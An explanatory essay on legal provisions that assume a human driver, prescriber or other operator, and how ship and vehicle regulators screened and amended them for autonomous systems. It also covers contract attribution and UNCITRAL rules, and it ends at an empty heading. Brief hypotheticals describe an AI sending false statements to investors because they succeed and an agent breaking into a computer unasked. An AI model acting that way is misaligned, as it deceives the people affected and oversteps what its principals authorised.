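# Laws that assume a responsible human operator, and how to repair them for AI agents

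## What the law relies on a human operator for

Many laws regulate an activity through the person who carries it out. Traffic codes impose duties on drivers, and drug laws allow certain professionals to prescribe, with penalties for abusing that power. For most of legal history, legislators didn't have to specify that drivers and prescribers were human, because only humans could do these jobs. AI systems now do some of this work with no person deciding at the critical moment. Such laws may then apply to nobody, or to somebody who had no say in what happened.

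At a hypothetical clinic in the United States, the manager tells an AI agent on Monday morning to keep the clinic stocked, keep the bank balance above a set figure and handle routine refills. That afternoon, the agent orders gloves and syringes from a wholesaler. The bill would push the balance too low, so the agent sells some of the clinic's shares in a small device company, after exchanging messages with the buyer about how the company is doing. It renews a patient's prescription for a sleeping tablet that US law treats as a controlled substance, then sends a driverless car to take the tablets from the pharmacy to the patient. The manager finds out about all of this on Tuesday.

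Each of those acts falls under a law written with a person in mind. The wholesaler has a contract with the clinic only if the order counts as the clinic's own, even though no human at the clinic read the terms. If one of the messages to the share buyer was false, liability under US securities fraud law requires scienter, meaning guilty knowledge or intent, and it is unclear whose knowledge or intent would count. A federal rule allows only an "individual practitioner" to prescribe controlled drugs. If the car runs a red light, the police officer who stops it has no human driver to cite.

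An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as ordering, trading or driving, without a person approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and includes vehicles, robots and agents that other agents create. The EU's AI Act contains no legal definition of "agent", according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). That paper instead describes agents by what they do: break a goal into steps, use outside tools, carry out the steps without approval for each, change things in the world, and adjust the plan to the results.

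Missing approval causes the legal problem, and approval can be missing for only some of an agent's actions. The problem can therefore arise with agents that are not fully autonomous, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, puts most agents in that category. If the clinic's manager had clicked "approve" only for the syringes, no human would have decided on anything else.

The operator is the person whom a law treats as performing or controlling the regulated act: a driver, a trader, a prescriber, a ship's master. (Lawyers also use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 survey of scholarship, notes that most law on delegation presumes legally recognised actors on both sides, and software is not one.)

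### Explicit and implicit human assumptions

A human assumption is a feature of a legal provision that works only if a person performs the act, whether or not the text says so. Some are explicit, in nouns like "driver" and "individual practitioner". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that US laws sometimes define the driver by where a person sits rather than by who is guiding the car. This raises the question of whether someone asleep in a fully automated car is responsible for hitting a pedestrian. If the seat is empty, as in the clinic's car, that definition identifies no driver.

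Implicit assumptions are harder to spot because the law's wording doesn't state them. A signature requirement assumes that somebody could have read the page. An offence of intending to deceive assumes a mind, and a duty to stop after a collision and give one's name assumes somebody at the scene. Consumer law also makes a large assumption of this kind. Christoph Busch argues, in work summarised by the Regulatory Review, that product disclosure rules are useful only if a buyer evaluates the information, and that a shopping agent may buy without any human having seen that information.

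New law can rest on the same assumption. A 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register, requires the US Attorney General to prioritise computer-crime enforcement against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That phrase assumes a person who uses AI as a tool for the break-in, so it fits badly when an agent breaks in unasked while carrying out an innocent task.

### Six functions of the operator

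Repairing a law that assumes a human operator requires finding the assumption and then replacing whatever the human supplied. A law can rely on a human operator for six things.

Most basically, the law relies on a human operator for an act it can attribute to someone. When a tenant signs a lease, nobody has to argue about who took the flat. Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons says liability systems typically assign responsibility to the person or company whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm. Attribution is the legal rule that determines whose act something counts as, and for the clinic's syringes it has to connect the clinic with an order that no human placed.

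Many laws also require a particular state of mind. A shopper who absent-mindedly walks out with an umbrella, for example, is not a thief. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a case similar to the clinic's share sale. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, a false statement is an offence only if its maker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The company did not know. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which could be hard if the system had performed well in tests. Possibly nobody has committed a crime, even though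 investors lost money because of the false statements.

Charging the company does not solve this problem, because the law generally gives a company a state of mind by attributing a human's thoughts to it. *Operational Agency* (2026), which examines culpability for AI systems, reaches the same conclusion about the US doctrine that makes companies criminally liable for their employees. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more generally, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), that using an AI program might shield people from liability that depends on intention.

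The law uses the driving test to certify that a driver is competent. A licence records that a particular person once showed enough skill, and the law reasonably assumes that the person will still have it next year. That assumption is weaker for software, which its developer can replace overnight.

The law also relies on the operator to pay attention and stay in control. A lifeguard at a swimming pool has to watch the water and be able to jump in, and neither is much use without the other. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight of AI is meaningful only when the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

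The last two functions, someone to sanction and someone to pay, seem similar, but different parties can fill them. A driver who speeds gets penalty points and may lose their licence, and an insurer cannot serve a driving ban for them. If the driver reverses into a neighbour's wall, they owe the neighbour for the damage, which an insurer can pay.

A single provision can lean on nearly all of these at once. The US rule on controlled drugs, which the government's online code of regulations prints as the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, runs to a few sentences:

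| Words of the rule | What they rely on |
|---|---|
| "by an individual practitioner" | An attributable act, and certified competence |
| "for a legitimate medical purpose" | A state of mind |
| "in the usual course of his professional practice" | Attention and control: somebody considered this patient |
| "responsibility for the proper prescribing and dispensing" | Someone to sanction |
| "subject to the penalties" | Someone to sanction |

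The competence requirement comes from a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which limits prescribing to practitioners who are authorised by their licensing jurisdiction and are federally registered or exempt. Only payment is missing, and ordinary malpractice law supplies that. If Congress or the agency simply added "or an approved AI system" after "individual practitioner", the clinic's refill would have a lawful prescriber. But the rule would still place responsibility on a prescriber that cannot bear it, and the penalties for bad prescribing would have no effect on it. The pharmacist would still be responsible, since the rule gives whoever fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility", but a pharmacist who has never met the patient is a poor substitute for a doctor who has.

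### Kinds of liability

Liability means being legally responsible for something, and there are three broad kinds. In a civil case, one party sues another, usually for money, and normally has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction may lead to a fine or prison. Regulatory liability is to the public body that licenses or supervises an activity, which can impose fines or withdraw permission. A doctor who sells prescriptions for cash may face all three.

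Most civil claims over accidents rest on negligence. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) describes negligence as a general duty to take reasonable care, which a person breaches by failing to act as a reasonably prudent person would and so causing foreseeable harm. A victim can therefore be left without compensation when everyone has taken reasonable care. The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning, although its makers had tested it heavily and followed every standard. The harm was probably foreseeable, because courts count even small risks and any machine moving around a home might hurt a child. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and the negligence claim fails.

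Strict liability removes that defence, so the defendant is liable for the harm however careful it was. Legislators and courts have kept it for special cases such as abnormally dangerous activities and defective products. In England, the product rules probably apply to AI mainly when it is part of a physical object, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). This is a law firm's summary of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law treats new technology. If the clinic were in London, a cyclist hit by the car might have a strict liability claim against its manufacturer, but someone who lost money because the ordering software made a mistake probably would not have one.

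Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. A clinic pays if its nurse carelessly orders the wrong drug, but the doctrine does not apply if an AI agent makes the same mistake. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the taskforce's reasoning that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and an AI is not a legal person. The injured party then has to show that the clinic was at fault in how it chose, configured or supervised the software. Patients are better protected than strangers because a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is "non-delegable". The hospital is therefore likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent.

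### Why agents strain these laws more than earlier machines

Machines have long performed acts with legal effect. A vending machine sells goods, and a bank's computer pays the rent on the first of the month. The law could deal with both because a person had fixed the rule in advance and lawyers could trace the act back to that person. The Law Commission contrasts older rule-based AI, whose developers supplied the rules and which gave the same output for the same input, with current systems, which are harder to predict. The clinic's manager asked for a minimum bank balance, but the agent chose which shares to sell, to whom and with what message. Those choices can't be worked out from the manager's instruction.

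Unlike a vending machine, an agent can also move into new kinds of work, and its legal position changes when it does. Nannini and colleagues, mapping common uses of agents onto EU law, find that the applicable rules depend on the field, the agent's external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect, while the underlying software is mostly the same. In their mapping, an accounting agent that reads invoices comes under data protection law. If it goes on to assess someone's creditworthiness, it becomes a high-risk system under the AI Act, and if it gives investment advice, financial services rules apply as well. At the clinic, one general instruction led the agent to act under four bodies of law in an afternoon, and nobody trained in any of them was watching.

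Tracing is even harder when agents act quickly and in large numbers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example set in 2030, in which a householder taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that authorised the connection. Outside the story, copying an agent and deleting the copies are ordinary operations, with no equivalent for a human trader or driver.

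The householder's agents also handed work to one another, which the old law of delegation covers only partly. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), considers the rules that let a human agent appoint a subagent with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when agent and principal cannot communicate. Courts could perhaps adapt those rules, but Kolt doubts that they would fully solve the problem when delegation is widespread. Artzt and deVadoss describe the practical danger that a downstream agent may treat an earlier agent's error as fact and take an irreversible action based on it before any human has reviewed the chain.

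An agent also cannot go to prison or pay a fine with its own money. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that modern law always directs its commands at human beings in the end, even when it regulates companies. O'Keefe writes elsewhere that, as the law stands, telling AIs to follow it is a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law". A vending machine cannot be punished either, but sanctioning its owner changes what the machine sells, because the owner chose the goods and the price. Fining the clinic's manager may well make managers more careful about which agents they use and what they let those agents do, but it cannot deter a decision that the manager did not foresee.

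Lawyers disagree about how much new law this calls for. According to Freshfields' summary, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the taskforce's statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, finds that English law can generally cope. It also finds it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, in an article that the Regulatory Review also covers, thinks that tort law, the civil law of wrongs, needs only targeted refinements. They may well be right, but both are writing about compensation, and the taskforce covers only non-deliberate harm in private law. Compensation is probably the easiest of the six functions to fill without a human operator, because an insured company can pay for a bad order without having known about it, watched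 it happen or passed an exam.

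## Finding the provisions that assume a human

The first step in repairing the clinic's laws is to read them and list the provisions that no longer work. Regulators of ships and motor vehicles have already done this for large bodies of rules. Their methods should carry over to other fields if the reviewer also asks which of the operator's six functions each provision relies on. Transport regulators can often skip that question because the answer is usually attention and control, but in securities or drug law it could be any of the six.

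### Shipping: sort each provision, then choose a remedy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, reviewed its safety treaties from 2017 to May 2021. The treaties it reviewed include SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and the conventions on collisions, crew training, and search and rescue (IMO, 2021).

"Autonomous ship" could mean a ferry with a clever autopilot or a freighter with nobody on board. The reviewers therefore worked with four degrees of autonomy:

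- Degree One: seafarers are on board, and software automates some processes and supports their decisions.
- Degree Two: somebody controls the ship remotely, but seafarers are on board.
- Degree Three: somebody controls the ship remotely, and no seafarers are on board.
- Degree Four: the ship is fully autonomous.

The degree matters because a provision can work at one degree and fail at another. For example, a treaty might require a fire alarm to sound on the bridge. An officer hears it at Degree One, but at Degree Three the bridge is empty and the only person who could respond is in an office on land.

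The first step was to put each provision into one of four categories:

- A: it applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- B: it applies, does not prevent them from operating, and needs no action.
- C: it applies and does not prevent them from operating, but it may need amendment or clarification, or may contain a gap.
- D: it does not apply to autonomous ships.

The alarm rule belongs in category C at Degree Three, and a reviewer should probably spend the most time on category C. Reviewers tend to learn of category A provisions anyway, because a shipowner who cannot comply with a rule will complain. But the owner of an uncrewed ship can comply fully with the alarm rule, and so has no reason to mention that no one is aboard to hear the alarm.

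The laws that apply to the clinic divide in a similar way. The federal rule on controlled drugs is in category A, because software is not an "individual practitioner". A rule requiring sellers to disclose their terms is in category C, because the wholesaler can comply by sending the terms to the agent.

For the second step, the reviewers chose among four options for dealing with each provision:

- I: use an equivalence that the treaty already allows, or agree on an interpretation.
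- II: amend the existing treaty.
- III: write a new one.
- IV: do none of these.

An equivalence clause lets a government accept a different arrangement that works as well as the one in the text. The reviewers could combine the first three options, for example by agreeing on an interpretation for now and amending the treaty later.

The exercise found eleven gaps that recurred across different treaties. The IMO gave high priority to terminology, especially to what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean on a remotely controlled or autonomous ship. It also singled out the questions of what a remote control centre on land must be able to do and whether the person working there counts as a seafarer. A remote operator who counts as a seafarer presumably needs a seafarer's training and certificates.

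Other gaps concerned manual operations and alarms on the bridge, watchkeeping, and the information that a ship has to carry for safe operation. Some provisions rely on people on board to fight fires, secure cargo or carry out maintenance. Search and rescue was another gap, because a ship with no crew would have trouble pulling a survivor out of the water. Most of these gaps involve functions that the law relies on a human operator to perform. Watchkeeping provides attention and control, a seafarer's certificate is evidence of competence, and the master is, among other things, a person who can be sanctioned.

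Because the gaps affected so many treaties, the IMO's safety committee preferred a single new instrument to many separate amendments. Separate amendments could easily have defined "master" differently for a ship with nobody on board. The committee also wanted the instrument to be goal-based, specifying what a ship must achieve but not how, so that one text could serve all four degrees of autonomy. This preference led to the autonomous-ship code.

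### Motor vehicles: 92 amendments

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes technical rules for parts such as brakes, horns and seats. It took the other route and amended its old regulations one at a time. It also wrote a new regulation for automated driving systems (ADS), which are hardware and software that perform the whole real-time task of driving on a sustained basis. Amending each regulation separately is reasonable for rules about parts, because a laboratory that tests horns works from the horn regulation.

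The screening began in September 2022, when the forum's working party on automated vehicles endorsed UNECE's guidance document, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Screening of UN Regulations and GTRs* (2022). Each working party then reviewed its own regulations. The US representative on the automated-vehicles group said its work had two phases, identifying obstacles and then removing them.

The noise and tyres working party was among the first to report. By February 2023 it had made a preliminary pass through 21 regulations and picked out 13 for further consideration, according to UNECE's *Report of Special Interest Group on Automated Vehicle Regulation Screening (SIG AVRS)* (2023). By September 2025 it had adopted amendments to five regulations and was expecting two more, according to the session report with UNECE's *TF AVRS Guidelines of TF on Automated Vehicle Regulation Screening* (2025).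 Nearly half of the 13 apparently needed no amendment from this group. That is a sensible result for a first pass, because an unnecessary check takes only an afternoon's reading, and a missed provision may go unnoticed for years.

The general safety working party finished its screening in March 2023. According to UNECE's *AVRS task force* (2023), much of the remaining work was rewording references to terms like "driver" and "steering wheel". Other findings were harder to fix by rewording. Tell-tales, or dashboard warning lights, are of little use without a driver to see them. The group also asked what should happen when children travel on a bus without a driver. It referred both matters to the forum for discussion.

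Definitions slowed the work. The 2022 guidance used the term "dual mode" for certain vehicles, and a year later delegates could not agree on what it covered. One delegate said it meant vehicles in which control can pass between a human and the system, and France's representative thought that a car with automated valet parking would count too. Canada and the United States advised caution about using the term. The working party instead described the vehicles it meant, those with both an ADS and the normal equipment for manual driving. According to the discussion of UNECE's *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Regulation Screening (TF AVRS): Guidelines*, the noise and tyres group also had to wait for definitions that the automated-vehicles group was supposed to develop.

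In November 2025 the chairs of the screening groups warned that they might be late and suggested spreading the amendments over two sessions. According to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the forum insisted on June 2026. The working party on crash protection adopted eighteen proposals at its next meeting. The texts also had to be made consistent before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, summarises a single document that corrects footnotes, test masses, signals and category definitions in about sixty of the proposals. The need for so many corrections makes the IMO's preference for one code look wiser.

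The forum met its deadline. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of 92 amendments along with the new ADS regulation, and the screening groups' status report, UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), counts 88 regulations among them. The forum's simple procedure helped make so many amendments feasible. As the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains, a qualified majority can adopt an amendment, which then takes effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months. A single new law is more attractive where a parliament must spend time on every amendment.

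### The US review: read the tests as well

An earlier US review, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020), covered fewer rules in more depth. It examined twelve federal vehicle safety standards for NHTSA, the road safety agency. Six help to avoid crashes and cover things like lamps, gear selection and tyre pressure. The other six protect people in a crash and cover things like head restraints and door locks. The review took a year and a half and runs to 248 pages.

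The researchers called their method "technical translation". For each standard, they looked for wording that would let an inspector check a vehicle with no manual driving controls, and they offered options where more than one might work. They also had a category for the reasons they couldn't translate a requirement. This is worth copying because a reviewer who has to write down why they can't reword a provision may discover that the difficulty isn't about wording.

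The US review was also right to cover the government's test procedures and the outside technical standards that the rules cite, because a rule can look neutral while its test needs a human. For instance, a requirement that a parked vehicle must not roll away doesn't mention drivers, but an inspector whose instructions begin with pressing the brake pedal cannot test a vehicle without one. The UN groups had the same problem, and by June 2026 they listed "test modes" among the issues they had closed. One of the UN task forces had circulated the US review among its own papers in March 2025, according to the index in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

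Outside transport, the equivalent of a test procedure might be an application form, a regulator's inspection manual or a professional body's code. A law could allow software to prescribe medicine while the registration form still requires the applicant's medical school and date of birth.

### One provision worked through

UN Regulation 39 covers speedometers and odometers. A 2010 version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the speedometer display to be "located within the direct field of view of the driver" and "clearly legible both day and night". A driverless shuttle cannot comply because it has no driver.

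The first step is to decide how far the human is absent. In an ordinary car, a person is driving. In a car with both an ADS and manual controls, a person drives some of the time. A vehicle with no manual controls has no driver at all. Applying the IMO's categories to these vehicles gives three different answers for the same words:

| Situation | Category | Reason | Treatment in the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
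| A person is driving | B | The driver needs to see the speed | The rule stays |
| The ADS is driving a car that also has manual controls | C | The car complies, but nobody needs to look at the display | The rule is off while the automated feature is active |
| The vehicle has no manual controls | A | There is no driver whose field of view could contain the display | The rule does not apply |

The next step is to name the function. Paragraph 5.1 relies mainly on attention and control, since drivers who can see their speed can correct it. It also somewhat supports the function of having someone to sanction, because fining a driver for speeding is fairer if the car displayed its speed. The provision has nothing to do with certified competence or payment.

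Human drivers use the speedometer to keep to the speed limit. An ADS can measure its speed without a display, but another rule still has to make it keep to the limit. The new ADS regulation does this by requiring manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Without that requirement, exempting driverless vehicles from the speedometer rule would remove a safeguard without replacing it.

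The remedy is then option II, amendment. Option I would be an interpretation that "driver" includes the ADS, but an ADS has no direct field of view, and a manufacturer might have to point a camera at a dial to satisfy the rule. The forum's drafters disapplied the requirement instead. In the summary of UNECE's *UN R39*, speedometer requirements "do not apply to vehicles of categories X and Y", which are new categories for vehicles without a driver or manual controls. They also do not apply while a specified type of automated feature is active. The before and after can therefore be put side by side:

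| Before | After, in summary |
|---|---|
| The display must be in the driver's direct field of view and legible day and night | Same requirement for a person who is driving; no speedometer requirement for categories X and Y, or while the automated feature is active |

Even for one dial, the formal proposal changes about a dozen existing paragraphs and adds several more, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. The last step is to check the neighbouring provisions, and the difficult one here was the odometer. A July 2025 draft, UNECE's *UN R39* (2025), made the odometer display optional for driverless vehicles. The later version requires one and lets authorised persons read it. Drivers aren't the only people who use an odometer. Someone buying a used van wants to know how far it has gone, and an inspector might too. Whether they should be able to find out is a policy choice, although it first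 looked like a drafting question.

### How screening goes wrong

Searching the text for "driver" finds many provisions that assume a human, but it misses those where the assumption is implicit. It would miss the horn regulation, for example, under which a tester measures how loud the horn is in front of the car. A conventional car has one front because its human driver faces one way, but a driverless shuttle may be built to run equally well in both directions. A proposal that UNECE (2025) published therefore defines a "bi-directional vehicle" and requires a separate sound measurement for each front.

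A definition can also contain the assumption of a human. Vehicle rules use the term "mass in running order", which has traditionally included the driver's weight. Any rule that uses the term therefore assumes a driver, even if it mentions only mass. UNECE's *UN R168* (2026) proposes to leave the driver's mass out for categories X and Y, and is dated August 2026, two months after the main package. The regulation on parts that stick out from a car's body had a similar problem with geometry, and UNECE's *UN R26* (2025) redefines a reference plane for vehicles without a driver.

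The best protection against this mistake is to list what the human does and then look for rules that depend on each item. The UN groups did some of this in 2025, when they listed the non-driving tasks in a driver's job. A bus driver also checks that the doors are clear and gets help for a passenger who has collapsed. For the clinic, a reviewer could follow a doctor through an ordinary refill and write down everything the doctor notices, including things that no law mentions.

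Changing "driver" to "driver or automated driving system" wherever it appears would be quick, but it would cause a different problem. In the speedometer regulation, the change might let a manufacturer comply by sending the speed only to the automated system, even in a car that a person also drives. That person would then have no speedometer when they took over. A reviewer cannot treat the old rules as obsolete, because in a car with both kinds of control, the human rule and the machine rule may apply within a minute of each other.

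The general safety working party's drafts mostly avoid this by exempting a narrow group of vehicles from a narrow group of provisions. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation on fuel tanks and fire risk exempts vehicles without manual controls only from the provisions meant for vehicles that have them. UNECE's *UN R35* (2025) exempts automated vehicles without foot controls from the whole regulation on foot controls, which makes sense because they have no foot controls to regulate.

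UNECE's *UN R67* (2025) takes a riskier approach to vehicles that run on liquefied petroleum gas. If a vehicle has no driver, driver's compartment or manual controls, a catch-all clause removes any provisions about them that the amendment has not already dealt with. The clause covers references that the reviewers missed, but it also removes provisions whose function nobody has considered. For example, if one of them required a warning to the driver about the gas supply, the vehicle would lose that warning while still carrying the gas.

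UNECE's *UN R102* (2025), a draft since replaced by a later one, covers close-coupling devices, which connect a towing vehicle to its trailer. It would send warning signals meant for the driver to the ADS instead, and add provisions for assessing how the ADS responds. This takes more drafting than a catch-all, but it replaces the driver's attention, which the original rule relied on.

Reviewers can also settle a policy question while thinking they are only tidying the language. The clearest case is whether a driverless bus may carry unsupervised children. In 2023 the UK's expert suggested that technical requirements should reflect how a vehicle is used, including by children and disabled people. The car manufacturers' association replied that use was a matter for the separate UN forum on road traffic safety, which is responsible for the road traffic conventions. Two years later Germany's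 expert wanted provisions that would expressly prevent automated vehicles from carrying unsupervised children, and the manufacturers again pointed to the other forum's work, according to UNECE's *TF-AVRS* (2025).

Both sides had a point. Engineers who write seat-belt rules have no special authority to decide when a seven-year-old may travel alone. But if they delete the references to a driver, they may permit it by accident, and the other forum may not notice. The IMO handled this better by marking its high-priority issues as needing a policy-level decision before anyone drafted the solution. A reviewer in any field can do the same by keeping a separate list of questions that two competent drafters, both trying to preserve the old rule, would answer differently. Each question needs a named body to decide it and a deadline, since drafting the rest of the text may have to wait for the answer.

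The vehicle forum still has such a list. Its June 2026 status report leaves open the crash rules for category Y and the lamps that would mark a vehicle as automated, and it notes that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own categories. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft minutes, one of the screening task forces agreed in October 2026 to disband and left ADS energy consumption for its parent working party to address separately.

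## Contracts: whose act it is when an agent buys or sells

People ask whether an agent's order made a contract only when something goes wrong. The clinic may want to get out of the deal because its agent ordered a hundred times too many gloves and syringes from the wholesaler, or because the price fell before delivery. Legislators have worked on contracts made by machines since the 1990s and have mostly solved the problem for ordinary orders, but they have not settled who bears the loss when an agent does something its user would never have approved.

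### Agreement, authority and mistake

A contract requires one party to accept another's offer, and both to intend legal consequences. Someone who makes a contract on a party's behalf needs authority, which normally begins with that party's consent to be represented. Courts sometimes release a party that made a serious mistake, but to do so they must ask what each side believed and what it knew about the other, and nobody at the clinic had any belief about gloves when its order went out.

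Courts removed much of this difficulty long before computers by adopting the objective theory of contract. Under this theory, they hold a party to what a reasonable person would have understood its words and conduct to mean, whatever it privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell his farm for $50,000. He later insisted he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

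The wholesaler is in much the same position as that buyer. An order arrives through the clinic's account in the usual form, and it looks like the clinic's order whether a nurse or a program composed it. US courts were reasoning this way about computers by 1972, when an appeal court heard a case in which State Farm's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed insurance policy after he had an accident. State Farm blamed the computer. The court remarked, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the insurer to the policy.

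The objective theory doesn't identify whose order this is if the clinic denies all connection with it. It also has an exception when one party knows the other didn't mean what it said, so a court dealing with a mistake still has to ask what each party knew.

### Why software is not an agent in agency law

Agency law might seem the obvious place to look, since it already explains how one party can bind another. But in US law both sides of an agency relationship have to be persons. Section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software can do neither, and the official comment classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Agency also requires the agent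 to consent to acting for the principal, and a program has no consent to give. (A legislature could get round all this by granting software legal personality, which raises problems of its own.)

Calling the software a tool gives the clinic less protection than it would have with an employee. Suppose the clinic authorizes an employee to spend $1,000 and the employee orders $100,000 worth of gloves. The clinic can argue that the employee had no authority to place the order, and it will win unless its own conduct led the wholesaler to believe otherwise. The clinic can't make that argument about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. According to the same comment, a program that malfunctions in ways its user didn't anticipate has the same legal consequences as any other faulty instrument.

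### The first statutes, 1999 to 2005

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a template for state law that every state except New York has adopted. It calls software an "electronic agent", although its drafters regarded the software as a tool. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked.

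Section 9 helps less than it seems to, because the dispute is over whether the order was the clinic's act. The drafters explain in their comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. They also recognized that this might not always hold, because artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously as well as automatically. They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

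Section 10 deals mostly with human errors. An individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. This protects a nurse who types an extra zero into the wholesaler's website, but not the clinic when its own software adds the zero.

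Another part of section 10, which covers agreed security procedures, is more useful to businesses. Suppose the clinic and the wholesaler agree to send a confirmation query for any order above 1,000 boxes. If the wholesaler skips the query and would have caught the error by sending it, the clinic can avoid the order, as long as the clinic followed the procedure itself. The ordinary law of mistake governs everything else.

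The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, so long as the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act again leaves attribution to other law.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a similar rule in its 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts. Under Article 12, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a human, cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed each step. Article 14 lets people withdraw their typing errors on conditions like those in UETA. Ratification has been slow. El Salvador became the twentieth party in April 2025, according to El Salvador in English's *What El Salvador's Ratification of UN E-Commerce Convention Means for the Region* (2025).

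### The 2024 Model Law, article by article

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template for legislation and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including systems whose output nobody can predict from the input. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest that software has a will.

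The drafters also chose not to identify the functions of legal requirements that assume a human, or to prescribe how a machine might meet them. They assumed instead that existing contract law could work once a few obstacles were removed. The resulting rules handle attribution well but do little to resolve questions about state of mind.

Under Article 5, a court may not hold a contract invalid solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The 2005 convention already had this rule for contract formation, and Article 5 extends it to individual actions at any stage, such as an insurer's system rejecting a claim. A separate paragraph on contracts that a system performs is optional. Some delegates feared that enacting it would imply that such contracts had been invalid before. A court can still strike down a contract on other grounds, for instance because the parties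 had agreed that a human must sign.

Article 7 supplies the attribution rule that the earlier US statutes left to other law. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, they follow it. Otherwise an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL chose the user because earlier texts had assumed that businesses ran their own software, whereas many now rent it from a provider they barely control. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. On these factors the order for gloves is the clinic's, even if its manager didn't know about it and another company's servers produced it.

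Under the same article, a user can't escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's reason is that attribution only connects an output to a person, and other law determines the legal consequences. The drafters considered a rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was to infer a party's knowledge or intention from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. They dropped the idea because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

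Article 8 gives limited relief from unexpected actions by an automated system. It is optional because many delegates thought it unnecessary and possibly harmful to domestic rules on mistake. It also departs from UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same law should apply to a contract whatever the medium, since it gives no relief to a human who places an equally absurd order.

Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law on the sole ground that it used an automated system. If a seller must tell customers about delivery charges and its sales bot fails to mention them, the seller has still broken the rule. An earlier proposal would have required whoever ran the system to make sure that it complied. The drafters dropped that proposal once they realised that the operator might be a third party with no part in the contract.

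No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. The August 2026 edition of UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts has no column for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). That isn't proof, since UNCITRAL warns elsewhere that its lists include only enactments it has heard about. Countries may also adopt the rules indirectly. The Commonwealth published a Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025 to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. UNCITRAL's secretariat has also drafted a single text that merges UNCITRAL's six instruments on electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026).

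### Article 8 with numbers

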